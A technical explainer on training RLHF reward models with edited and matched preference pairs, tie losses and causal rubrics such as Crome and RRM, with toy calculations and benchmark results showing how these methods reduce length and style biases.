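loss ≈ −log σ((sum of rewards for new tokens − sum of rewards for replaced tokens) / T)

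Suppose each of the 12 words in the Python answer is one token. If the model gives L[-1] a reward of 6 and L[0] a reward of −6, the scores differ by 12/12 = 1, and the probability of preferring the correct answer is 0.73.

Real edits meet these conditions only approximately. The model's score for each token depends on the text before it, so an unchanged word can receive a different reward if an earlier word changes. If the edit adds words, the rewards of the shared tokens are averaged over more tokens and no longer cancel exactly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that their way of allocating rewards works.

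They tested it by training LLaMA-7B with PPO and asking Claude to compare its answers with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Standard PPO won 46.5 percent of comparisons. Edited pairs with one reward per response raised this to 51.2 percent, and token-level rewards raised it to 51.6 percent, with each figure plus or minus 1.8 points. Nearly all of the gain came with the switch to edited pairs, but the edits may not explain all of it, because the figure for standard PPO comes from the AlpacaFarm publication and not from a new run. A Claude model also wrote the edits, so the judge may have favoured a policy that had learned from them. Token-level rewards did halve the time PPO needed to reach its best result, from four hours to two.

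The reward model's accuracy rose much more, from 58.2 percent with the original pairs to 85.2 percent with the edited ones. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the evaluation pairs were edited too. If they were, the reward model may have scored higher mostly because it learned to recognize Claude's edits.

After bridging, Jiang and colleagues give the changed tokens more weight in direct policy training. An unchanged token has a weight of 1, and a changed token has a weight of 1 + min(1/p, δ), where p is the probability the policy assigns to the token and δ is a cap. With δ = 3, a changed token has a weight of 2 if its probability is 1, 3 if its probability is 0.5, and 4 if its probability is 1/3 or less. These weights apply to the new tokens in the repaired response and to the faulty tokens in the rejected one.

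All these methods treat a changed token as evidence of a fault, so their feedback is only as reliable as the teacher's editing. When Chai and colleagues tested models on program repair, more than a fifth of even the best models' changes were unnecessary, and token-level feedback would have penalized those lines too. The problem is milder for a reward model that gives one score per response, because an unnecessary change adds an irrelevant difference to the pair but does not mark any specific token as faulty.

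### Repair or degradation

Repair leaves the rejected response as a model wrote it and gives the chosen one some of the teacher's wording. Degradation does the opposite. The choice between them determines which mistakes the reward model learns about. A repaired pair contains a mistake that a language model actually made, such as reading 45 minutes as 0.45 hours. If the rejected response came from the policy or a similar model, the reward model will probably have to score responses with the same mistake during reinforcement learning. A teacher asked to spoil a correct solution may change 60 km to 70 km halfway through, a mistake that few models would make unprompted.

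Repair can only cover mistakes that occur in the sampled responses and that the teacher detects. If the teacher would make the same mistake as the small model, it will leave the error in place and may improve the wording around it. A trusted reference helps the teacher catch errors it would otherwise miss. Degradation can cover any mistake that a developer can describe, including rare ones. For example, a developer who worries about wrong drug doses can have the teacher alter the dose in a thousand correct answers, without having to collect real examples of that error.

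The two directions also produce pairs at different levels of quality. A lightly repaired version of a poor response is often still mediocre. A reward model trained only on such pairs gets little practice at telling good responses from excellent ones, which it must do once the policy has improved. The original pairs in RM-Distiller's training set do little to fill this gap, since small models wrote both responses. Degradation can start from the best responses available, such as expert answers, and make them only slightly worse.

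A degraded response is usually easier to check than a repaired one. If the original is known to be correct and the teacher changes the boiling point of water at sea level from 100 to 90 degrees Celsius, a reviewer only has to look at the changed figure to confirm that the new version is worse. To check a repair, the reviewer must understand the original fault and read all the new text, because the teacher may have added another fault while removing the first. Degrading a response is also easier for the teacher, which can introduce an error into a proof that it could never have found. These advantages depend on a correct original, however, because a change meant to damage a wrong response may instead correct it. Where a program can run tests or compare final answers, degraded and repaired responses are both easy to check.

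Jiang and colleagues compared the two directions. In the repair versions, GPT-4 improved the rejected response, and in the degradation versions it damaged the chosen one. They tested each direction with and without showing GPT-4 the other response as a reference. The table gives average accuracy for question answering and mathematics, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo for open-ended instructions.

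| Teacher's task | Reference | Questions | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the rejected response | Chosen response | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Improve the rejected response | None | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Damage the chosen response | Rejected response | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Damage the chosen response | None | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Repair with a reference did best on mathematics, questions and open-ended instructions. Its lead was at most 1.0 point on mathematics and 1.2 points on questions, but on open-ended instructions it led degradation with a reference by 3.5 points. Repairing without the reference lowered the result on open-ended instructions by 2.6 points, so using a reference mattered nearly as much as choosing repair over degradation.

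Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at degrading responses because their training rewards good writing, which leaves them poorly prepared to imitate subtle errors. As evidence, they report that repaired responses had a similarity in meaning of 0.88 to the original chosen ones, while degraded responses had a similarity of 0.73 to the original rejected ones. That gap would probably appear even if GPT-4 were equally good at both tasks, because correct answers to a question tend to resemble each other more than wrong answers do.

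The experiment also trained policies directly, which favours repair for a reason that may not apply to reward models. A reward model only has to rank the two responses, but a policy trained directly also partly learns to write like the chosen one. With repair, the chosen response includes GPT-4's improvements, while with degradation it is the original chosen response from the dataset.

RMBoost provides limited evidence from reward models themselves. In one variant, Shen and colleagues took a good response from an existing dataset as the chosen one, instead of having the model write it, and had the model make it worse. They trained a small Gemini model on these pairs together with human-labelled ones and measured its accuracy on human-labelled test pairs. Compared with standard RMBoost, accuracy rose from 68.0 to 68.8 percent on question answering and from 77.3 to 79.3 percent on summaries,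 but fell from 90.2 to 89.5 percent on UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues point out that the existing responses added high-quality text to the training data, which could explain the gains even if degradation itself had no benefit. Neither experiment isolates the effect of direction on a reward model, which would require repairs and degradations of similar size, made from the same prompts and equally good starting material.

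Developers can also have the teacher make some responses better and others worse, as RMBoost does by varying the preset label. If half of the rewrites are better than the originals and half are worse, the reward model can't lower its loss just by recognizing which response the teacher edited.

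## Why shared text should direct learning to the difference

Matched pairs are meant to keep a reward model from learning spurious features such as length, which are correlated with the label in unrelated pairs. An edit holds those features fixed. A feature with the same value in both responses adds nothing to the gap between their scores, so training doesn't change its weight. The reward model should therefore learn from whatever the edit changed.

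D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe the problem with unrelated pairs as one of credit assignment. If two responses differ in ten ways, the label doesn't show which difference made one better. Their example is a dataset of paired Reddit comments that may share only the post they reply to. The four steps can be checked in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### The update in a model with two features

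Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of numbers f, its features, and has a list of weights w, one for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the score, r = w·f. The chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is then w·(f(chosen) − f(rejected)).

The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(gap). Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), and the slope of the gap with respect to the weights is f(chosen) − f(rejected). Training moves the weights a small step downhill, so by the chain rule

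change in w = step size × (1 − σ(gap)) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

The middle factor is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order, so the step is larger for pairs the model gets wrong. The last factor sets the step's direction. If both responses have the same value for a feature, that feature's entry in the last factor is zero and its weight does not change.

This example uses two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length (in paragraphs), with both weights at zero and a step size of 1. The gap starts at 0, so the middle factor is 0.5. The table shows the weights after one step on each kind of pair and the resulting scores for two new answers.

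| Training pair | Difference | New weights | Short right answer (1, 1) | Long wrong answer (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: (1, 3) over (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Matched: (1, 1) over (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

After training on the unrelated pair, the model scores the long wrong answer higher. Repeating the pair does not help, because every step moves the weights in the same direction, so the length weight stays twice as large as the correctness weight. After training on the matched pair, the model ranks the two answers correctly.

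### How much harm the correlation does

A single unrelated pair makes the problem look worse than it is, because in a real dataset the better answer is sometimes the shorter one. Suppose the right answer is two paragraphs longer in 70 percent of pairs and two paragraphs shorter in the other 30 percent. The right answer is then 0.8 paragraphs longer on average, and one training step on the whole dataset gives weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.4 for length. The long wrong answer still scores higher than the short right one, 1.2 to 0.9.

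In the second step, the pairs with a shorter right answer count for more because the model now ranks them wrongly. The weights become (0.82, 0.36), so the short right answer scores 1.18 and the longer wrong answer scores 1.07. These pairs are a minority, but they have corrected the ranking without any editing.

This recovery depends on the model being able to recognize a correct answer as easily as a long one, but correctness is much harder for real models to detect. When a model can't tell which of two answers is correct, its correctness feature has the same value for both, and only length is left to predict the label. If the longer answer is usually chosen in those pairs, further training will not remove the model's preference for length. A pair that is perfectly matched except for an error the model can't detect produces no update, so it does no harm.

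Matched pairs should therefore help most in subjects where quality is hard to judge but style is easy to see. Where a reward model already detects errors reliably, a large and varied set of unrelated pairs may do nearly as well.

### Edits that also change the length

An edit often changes an answer's length, because repairing the answer can mean adding a missing step, condition or example. If the repair in the example lengthens the answer from 1 paragraph to 1.5, the difference becomes (1, 0.5) and the new weights are (0.5, 0.25). The short right answer and the long wrong one then tie at 0.75. If the repair adds more than half a paragraph, the wrong answer scores higher.

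Small additions can do more harm than large differences if they always go in the same direction. Suppose every repair adds 0.6 paragraphs. The weights on correctness and length then stay in the ratio 1 to 0.6 however long training continues, so the long wrong answer always scores higher. Suppose instead that the pairs are unrelated, and the right answer is two paragraphs longer 60 percent of the time and two paragraphs shorter otherwise. The average difference is only 0.4 paragraphs, and the model ranks the answers correctly after the first training step. Selecting pairs by edit distance would favour the repaired pairs, even though their consistent bias makes them the worse training set.

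D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much, and they attributed these changes mainly to the teacher misunderstanding the prompt. They also suggest designing the revision step so that it does not add length. Another option is to mix pairs where the chosen response is longer because a repair added a missing step with pairs where it is shorter because a false sentence was inserted into the rejected response. The length differences can then cancel.

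Experiments with direct policy training suggest that the teacher's instructions affect response length. Using DPO, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that a policy's responses grew by 966 characters after training on revised answers, compared with 341 after training on pairs of answers from the same model. In contrast, when Jiang and colleagues replaced the original pairs with edited ones and kept the DPO loss, responses became about a quarter shorter. Only D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked the teacher for more engaging answers, which invites extra text and may explain part of the difference, although the two experiments also used different original pairs.

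### A bias that is already there

A pair of responses with the same length leaves the model's weight on length unchanged, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore length. Suppose the model starts with weights of (0, 1) on correctness and length because earlier training taught it to favour long answers. The matched pair (1, 1) over (0, 1) has a score gap of 0, so one step changes the weights to (0.5, 1). The long wrong answer still scores 3, while the short right one scores 1.5.

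After eight steps of repeating the matched pair, the correctness weight passes 2, and the short right answer scores higher than the three-paragraph wrong answer. A four-paragraph wrong answer would still score higher than the short right one. Matched pairs can make correctness outweigh a limited difference in length, but they can't remove the weight on length.

Reducing that weight requires training pairs whose responses differ in length. An unrelated pair with the shorter answer chosen, (1, 1) over (0, 3), starts with a gap of −2, so the middle factor is 0.88, and one step changes the weights from (0, 1) to about (0.88, −0.76). This step overcorrects, because the model now penalizes length. A tie pair, with two equally good responses of different lengths, corrects the weight more gently because it pulls the two scores together.

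### Why the cancellation is only approximate in a deep network

A real reward model computes thousands of numbers from the text, and its last layer turns them into a score. The update formula still holds exactly for that last layer, with these numbers in place of f. But each number reflects many properties at once, rather than correctness or length alone, and the earlier layers that produce the numbers also change during training.

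A reward model usually reads text from left to right and computes the score from the last token's representation. Each token's representation depends on everything before it, so changing L[0] to L[-1] early in a response changes the representation of every later token, including the last, even if the later text is identical. Some of the numbers that change may also vary with length or tone. Shared words contribute to the training updates for both responses, but their contexts differ slightly, so their contributions only roughly cancel.

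Jiang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this from direct policy training. They measured the average gradient size during training for each of their six groups of pairs, sorted by edit distance. It was 3.31 in the closest group of original pairs, with an average distance of 0.57, and 13.00 in the most distant, at 0.95. More of the gradient cancels when two responses share more text. However, the closest group of edited pairs had a slightly larger gradient than the closest original pairs, 3.47, despite a smaller distance of 0.45. Gradient size also doesn't measure direction, so these figures can't show whether the remaining update concerned quality or style.

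Loss curves also don't show whether a model has learned the relevant difference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared pairs containing revised answers with pairs in which a stronger model had written a fresh answer. The two datasets produced very similar training curves, but the policies trained on them had completely different results on a later test. The researchers' explanation is that training can lower the loss by using any difference between chosen and rejected responses, relevant or not.

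A deep network can also learn a shortcut from a clean edit. The pair L[-1] over L[0] shows that L[-1] is the better answer when the user wants the last element. The model could lower its loss just as well by preferring the token -1 to the token 0 everywhere, but it would then misjudge answers to a prompt asking for the first element. Both responses have the same prompt, so training on a single pair does little to make the model use it. Adding a second pair, in which the prompt asks for the first element and L[0] is chosen, makes the shortcut useless.

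Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about text classifiers in *PairCFR*. They argue that a one-layer model can most quickly separate a text from its edited version by putting weight on the edited words, which leaves little weight on the unchanged context. A classifier trained on edits that swap "good" for "terrible" may then misread "This movie is not that good", where the meaning depends on "not".

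### Features that nobody edited

Cancellation removes every shared feature from the update, including ones that matter. If the example had completeness as a third feature and the teacher changed only correctness, the completeness weight would stay at zero, just like the length weight. The reward model would then give a full answer and a fragment the same score if both were correct.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, raised this objection to edited training data for classifiers. One of their examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence describes two children eating a pizza. An editor turns the true statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to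 "drinking". A model trained on such edits learns to check the verb, so it may miss a contradiction made by changing "two" to "three" that a model trained on ordinary examples might catch.

Joshi and He first analysed a linear model with genuine and spurious features. When edits change all the genuine features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones, as intended. When edits change only some of the genuine features, the unedited ones look spurious, so the model learns to ignore them too. They calculate that if the genuine and spurious features are equally strong in the original data, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits unless they cover more than about 77 percent of the genuine signal (measured by the squared size of the feature averages). The threshold is specific to their assumptions, but it shows that edits covering more than half of the genuine signal can still increase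 a model's error.

Joshi and He used the edited inference examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pretraining, on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions that all had the same type of edit. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited examples. They then tested each model on every type of edit. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

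| Training data | Words replaced | Text inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantities changed | Negation changed | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Edits that insert text | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

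Training on word replacements raised accuracy on that type by 4.5 points and lowered it on the other five by an average of 4.7. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on the other types by an average of 6.4 points, with a 14-point drop on negation. Results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the losses are too widespread to be chance. The exception was phrase replacement, a broad category that includes many kinds of change. Training on it did about as well on the other types as training on unedited examples.

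Edits can also create or strengthen a spurious correlation. Contradictions were already too common among the original examples containing a negation word such as "not", and editing made the imbalance worse. Accuracy fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent on examples with a negation word but no contradiction. Similarly, a teacher that usually repairs answers by adding a caveat could train a reward model to score answers with caveats higher.

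The objection does not hold equally for every task. Kaushik and colleagues had found that edited film reviews helped a classifier on unfamiliar text. For inference examples, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported that adding edited examples improved results on unfamiliar text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. This may be because reversing a review's opinion usually takes several changes in different places, while creating a contradiction often takes changing only one word. Each edited review would then cover more of the features that matter.

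The strength of the starting model also matters. On a different collection of inference examples, Joshi and He found that edited data changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7 to 60.2 percent but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. They suggest that a stronger model can already learn rare but useful features from ordinary examples, which leaves less for the edits to add. Reward models start from far stronger language models than BERT or RoBERTa, and they learn from comparisons instead of separate labelled examples. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to them, but the reason for it does, because features shared by both responses in a pair cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss.

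In reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit whatever the pairs failed to cover. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that when the true reward is linear, Bradley–Terry training converges, but a policy trained on the resulting reward model can still fail. A more cautious estimate of the reward gives better policies if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant differences. Pairs that all vary in the same attribute cover few of those differences.

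### Restoring coverage

One reply to the objection is to vary the edits. Joshi and He tested this by starting with insertions alone and adding one type of edit at a time, while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on the other collection of inference examples rose as they added types, but adding more edits of the same few types did not raise it. Edited data did better than ordinary data in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples and worse in larger ones.

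For a reward model, this means changing a different attribute in each pair. One edit might alter a fact, another drop a step, and a third make the tone rude. The dataset then covers many attributes while each pair isolates a single difference. Rewrites that improve several attributes at once also provide this coverage, but they bring back the credit assignment problem within each pair.

A developer can also mix in ordinary pairs. Joshi and He had to do this with a set of yes-or-no questions, because a model trained only on the edited questions did no better than guessing. They kept most of the original training set, and edits of one type made up only about 7 percent of the 9,427 examples. Training with negation edits then lowered accuracy on any other type by at most 2.6 points, while training with word replacements improved accuracy on every type. The tasks differ, so these results are only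 loosely comparable with the inference results, but a large majority of ordinary examples seems to have prevented most of the damage.

Qiu and colleagues get a similar effect by adding a term to the loss that pushes the network's representation of each text away from those of all texts in the same batch with a different label. One of these is the text's own edited version, which directs learning to the edit. The others are ordinary texts that differ in many ways, so the model also has to use the context. The method beat every alternative they tried on three of four unfamiliar test sets for both film reviews and inference, though some of the gains were small. They caution that large batches can weaken the effect of the edits because they contain many ordinary texts for each edited one.

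Including ordinary pairs in a reward model's training data also brings back the correlation with length. If half of the pairs in the two-feature example are matched and half are unrelated, the average difference is (1, 1), and one step gives weights of (0.5, 0.5). The long wrong answer again scores higher, 1.5 to 1.0. The two answers tie when there are three matched pairs for every unrelated one. That ratio depends on the lengths invented for the example, but any mixture involves the same trade-off.

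Zhou and colleagues train on such a mixture. On the 17 length cases in EvalBiasBench, their model got three right with GPT-4o as the teacher, compared with one for a model trained on unrelated pairs alone. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the number rose from two to five. Random guessing would get eight or nine right on average, so the bias towards length is still severe. The method also changes the training loss, so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

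## Teaching a reward model what to ignore

A reward model needs to be sensitive, meaning that its scores change when quality changes, and invariant, meaning that its scores don't change when only spurious features do. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes invariance as the reward being insensitive to non-causal attributes, such as length and style. A model can have one property without the other. A model that gives every response a score of 3 is invariant, but it is useless because its scores don't reflect quality. A model that rewards both correctness and length is sensitive to correctness, but it can still score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

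Matched pairs mainly make a reward model sensitive to the features that differ, because features that both responses share cancel in the update. In the two-feature example, training on one matched pair left a length-biased model with a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 1 on length, so it still preferred the long wrong answer. To learn to ignore spurious features, the model needs pairs that differ in those features and are labeled as ties.

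### How a tie pair changes the weights

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner, so training on tie pairs uses another loss, in which the gap is the difference between the two scores:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

This is the average of the two Bradley–Terry losses that the pair would have with either response marked as chosen. It is lowest at a gap of 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 or −2. Its slope is σ(gap) − 0.5, so a training step always pulls the scores together:

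change in w = −step size × (σ(gap) − 0.5) × (f(first) − f(second))

Suppose the model with weights (0.5, 1) trains on a tie between a three-paragraph correct answer, (1, 3), and a one-paragraph correct answer, (1, 1). Their scores differ by 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. With a step size of 1, the length weight falls by (0.88 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.76, to about 0.24, while the correctness weight stays at 0.5. The one-paragraph correct answer now scores 0.74 and the three-paragraph wrong answer scores 0.72, so one step corrects the ranking, compared with eight steps for the matched pair. A second step lowers the length weight below 0.01.

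A mistaken tie label makes the model less sensitive to errors. If the two responses are really (1, 1) and (0, 1), the same rule cuts the correctness weight from 0.5 to 0.38. The hard part is finding pairs that differ in style but are certain to be equally good.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

One way to get such pairs is to match a prompt with two responses written for other prompts. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines each preference pair with four responses from two other randomly drawn examples, which gives the prompt six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, which keeps its label. Eight pairs contain one response written for the prompt and one borrowed response, and the one written for the prompt is labeled as preferred. The other six pairs contain two borrowed responses and are labeled as ties. These rules assume that even the rejected response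 is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

The scheme balances spurious features without anyone having to list them. Across the eight mixed pairs, each response in the dataset is preferred four times at its own prompt and rejected four times at other prompts. A property of the text alone, such as its length, bold type or an opening like "Sure, here is the response", therefore can't predict those labels, so the model has to use the prompt. Ordinary pairs don't require this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that if a spurious feature is perfectly correlated with quality, it's impossible to tell from ordinary training data which of the two determines the label.

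The reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B, reads both responses together and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. Training on the extra pairs raised its RewardBench accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. A policy trained with DPO and guided by this model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, compared with 33.5 percent for a policy guided by the model trained without the extra pairs.

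However, the contrasts are coarse. A model can tell an answer about pasta from one about Python lists by matching topics, but that doesn't help it choose between L[-1] and L[0].

### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) combines the unrelated-prompt idea with matched pairs. Its method, Crome, was developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Crome starts from UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 preference pairs and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as the teacher.

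For each prompt, the teacher reads the question and both answers and names five mutually exclusive attributes that determine quality, with importance scores that add up to 1. It then lists five concrete elements that raise or lower each attribute. In one published example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the teacher chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). Format matters here because the user requested a table, though it would be a spurious feature for many prompts.

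The teacher next rewrites the responses one attribute at a time. It makes five degraded versions of the chosen response and five upgraded versions of the rejected one, so each original pair yields ten matched pairs. The teacher is told to change the named attribute significantly and keep everything else strictly the same. To lower accuracy in the example, the teacher kept the table but wrote that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. To lower conciseness, it added a cheerful opening and repeated itself. The shorter response is preferred in that pair, which works against a length bias. After verification and filtering, the whole training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

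Crome also produces tie pairs by attaching two answers, from either an original pair or an edited one, to an unrelated question. In an example from the version Srivastava and colleagues published in 2026, the question is about the RS232 and RS485 serial communication standards, and the answers are two similar summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy. Neither summary answers the question, so Crome labels the pair a tie.

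The edited pairs are useful as ties because an edit can change length or tone along with quality. In the earlier example, the repair added half a paragraph, and one step gave weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so the short right answer only tied with the long wrong one. Under an unrelated question, both answers in the edited pair have a correctness of 0 and differ only by the added half paragraph. A tie step on this pair lowers the length weight from 0.25 to 0.23, which puts the right answer slightly ahead. A tie step on two original answers that are two paragraphs apart would lower the weight from 0.25 to less than 0.01. The original pairs correct large and common differences much faster, but the edited pairs cover changes that may occur only in the teacher's rewrites.

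Srivastava and colleagues train on all the pairs together. As printed, their total loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry losses minus λ times the sum of the tie losses, with λ set to 1. The minus sign appears to be a misprint. Each tie loss is already positive, so subtracting it would reward the model for pushing tied scores apart, without any limit. The formula in the appendix has the same problem. The surrounding text says that the term should bring the gap close to 0, which requires adding it:

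total loss = sum of Bradley–Terry losses + λ × sum of tie losses

### Whether off-topic ties carry over

The two-feature model has a single length weight for every prompt, so whatever it learns from an off-topic tie also applies to on-topic answers. A deep network could instead learn to detect irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, but still reward length in relevant ones. This would be like adding a separate feature to the two-feature model for "length when on topic". That feature is 0 for both answers in an off-topic tie, so the tie would never change its weight.

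Srivastava and colleagues write that if a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to reward them only when the answer's content is relevant. The model would still prefer bullet points when choosing between two relevant answers.

They also tried ties under the original prompt, which avoid this problem. In causally aligned neutrals, the teacher rewrites the rejected response to match the quality of the chosen one while keeping the rejected response's style, and the rewrite and the chosen response form a tie. In paraphrase neutrals, the teacher rewords a response without changing its meaning. Both depend on the teacher matching the quality exactly. A paraphrase that drops a condition becomes a mistaken tie, which teaches the model that the condition does not matter. Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewritten rejected responses matched the chosen ones only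 imperfectly. Off-topic ties require no rewriting and are rarely mislabelled, although the label can be doubtful if one of the two answers contains insults or dangerous instructions.

### What the theorem requires

A theorem supports using single-attribute edits in an idealized setting. Each response has quality attributes and spurious attributes, and every attribute is either present or absent. The true reward depends on a few of the quality attributes and on pairs of them. Each edit flips one quality attribute and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. The learner is given the change in true reward from each edit, and it chooses the weights with the smallest total size that fit those changes.

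Under these conditions, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and the number of edits. The number of spurious attributes affects the error bound only through its logarithm, so going from 100 to 10,000 raises the affected part of the bound by about 40 percent. This helps because nobody can list every spurious feature of a text.

The theorem is limited evidence about real reward models. Its learner is given the exact change in reward, while preference labels show only which response is better, not by how much. Ideal edits also leave spurious attributes unchanged, so the data contain no information about those attributes' individual weights. The learner sets these weights to zero only because its learning method favours small weights. A reward model that already favours longer responses is under no comparable pressure to stop.

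The assumption that edits don't change spurious features also fails in the global warming example. To improve accuracy, the teacher expanded the rejected response's description of land use from 28 words to 51. The extra words explain how dark surfaces absorb heat, which would be hard to do without adding length. Srivastava and colleagues relax the assumption in their discussion, writing that changing a quality attribute can change spurious ones and vice versa. They give this as a reason for using ties. The 2026 version draws the relationship as running both ways and describes the causal model as conceptual, with the teacher's attributes standing in for the true ones.

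### Results on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained three versions of each reward model, all starting from Gemma-2-9B. The plain version used only the original pairs, the second added RRM's extra pairs, and the third added Crome's instead. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over three training runs.

| Type of model | Training data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
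|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome has the best average with both types of model. It leads RRM by 5.3 points with the pairwise model but only 2.0 with the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each response separately. The averages for Crome and RRM varied by less than 0.3 points between runs.

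Safety accounts for all of that 2.0-point lead. Over the other three categories, the Bradley–Terry model averages 85.9 percent with Crome and 86.9 percent with RRM. On Chat-Hard, where the wrong response is superficially appealing, Crome is 3.3 points behind RRM. A model that ignores style should do best in this category, so the result is some evidence against the claim that Crome teaches invariance better than RRM. Crome may trail here because many rejected responses in Chat-Hard answer a slightly different prompt, and RRM trains heavily on matching answers to prompts.

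Single runs on other base models show the same general pattern. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Bradley–Terry model averaged 72.7 percent with plain data, 78.2 with RRM and 80.8 with Crome, but Crome was again slightly behind RRM on Chat-Hard. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 65.5, 67.0 and 72.5, and Crome led on Chat-Hard.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, by contrast, Crome was slightly worse than the others, with a Bradley–Terry accuracy of 74.0, compared with 74.6 for plain training and 74.8 for RRM. One would expect a small loss on familiar data and a gain elsewhere if a model had stopped using a shortcut that works in its training set.

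### Altered wording and best-of-N

reWordBench, with its altered wording and layout, tests invariance more directly. The original items were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its description. The Bradley–Terry models scored 61.5 percent with plain data, 65.7 with RRM and 69.8 with Crome. The pairwise models scored 60.0, 64.7 and 72.7, and Crome did best on 21 of the 23 alterations.

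Crome had part of that lead before the items were altered. The Bradley–Terry model trained with Crome was 2.0 points ahead of RRM on the original RewardBench and 4.1 points ahead on the altered items, so about half of the 4.1-point lead comes from losing less accuracy when the wording changes. For the pairwise models, Srivastava and colleagues report a relative drop of 19.8 percent with Crome and 21.5 percent with RRM. Crome is only slightly more robust by this measure, and it still loses about a fifth of its accuracy to changes that should not matter.

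For best-of-N sampling, Gemma-2-9B generated several answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, the pairwise models each chose one, and GPT-4 compared their choices. With four answers to choose from, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 28.0 percent of comparisons and lost in 14.1 percent, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, it won 45.5 percent and lost 22.0 percent. Crome's choice won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, so its win rate grew mainly because ties became less common. This is probably because two models pick the same answer less often when they choose from a larger batch. Srivastava and colleagues instead present the growing win rate as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features, which are more likely to turn up in larger batches.

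They also measured how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request from the WildGuardTest safety set. When the reward model chose between two answers, this happened for between 32 and 33 percent of harmful prompts with all three models. With 32 answers, the rate rose to 39.4 percent with Crome, 41.7 percent with RRM and 42.1 percent with the plain model, so Crome slowed the increase but did not prevent it. Answers selected by Crome refused about 6 percent of harmless requests, close to the rates for the other two models. Crome also did best on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K at every number of answers tested.

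### How much depends on the teacher

Crome's results could come from Gemini's knowledge as much as from the design of the pairs. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by using Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, as the teacher for a pairwise reward model. Accuracy fell from 87.8 to 85.2 percent on RewardBench and from 72.7 to 67.9 percent on reWordBench. Both scores were still higher than RRM's, and the researchers conclude that the method does more than pass on the teacher's knowledge.

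The result supports that conclusion only in part. Without the stronger teacher, Crome's lead over RRM shrank by at least half, from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome's Chat-Hard score fell to 68.8 percent, below RRM's 72.0. Producing Crome's data also takes many teacher calls for every original pair, whereas RRM uses no teacher.

### Edited pairs without ties

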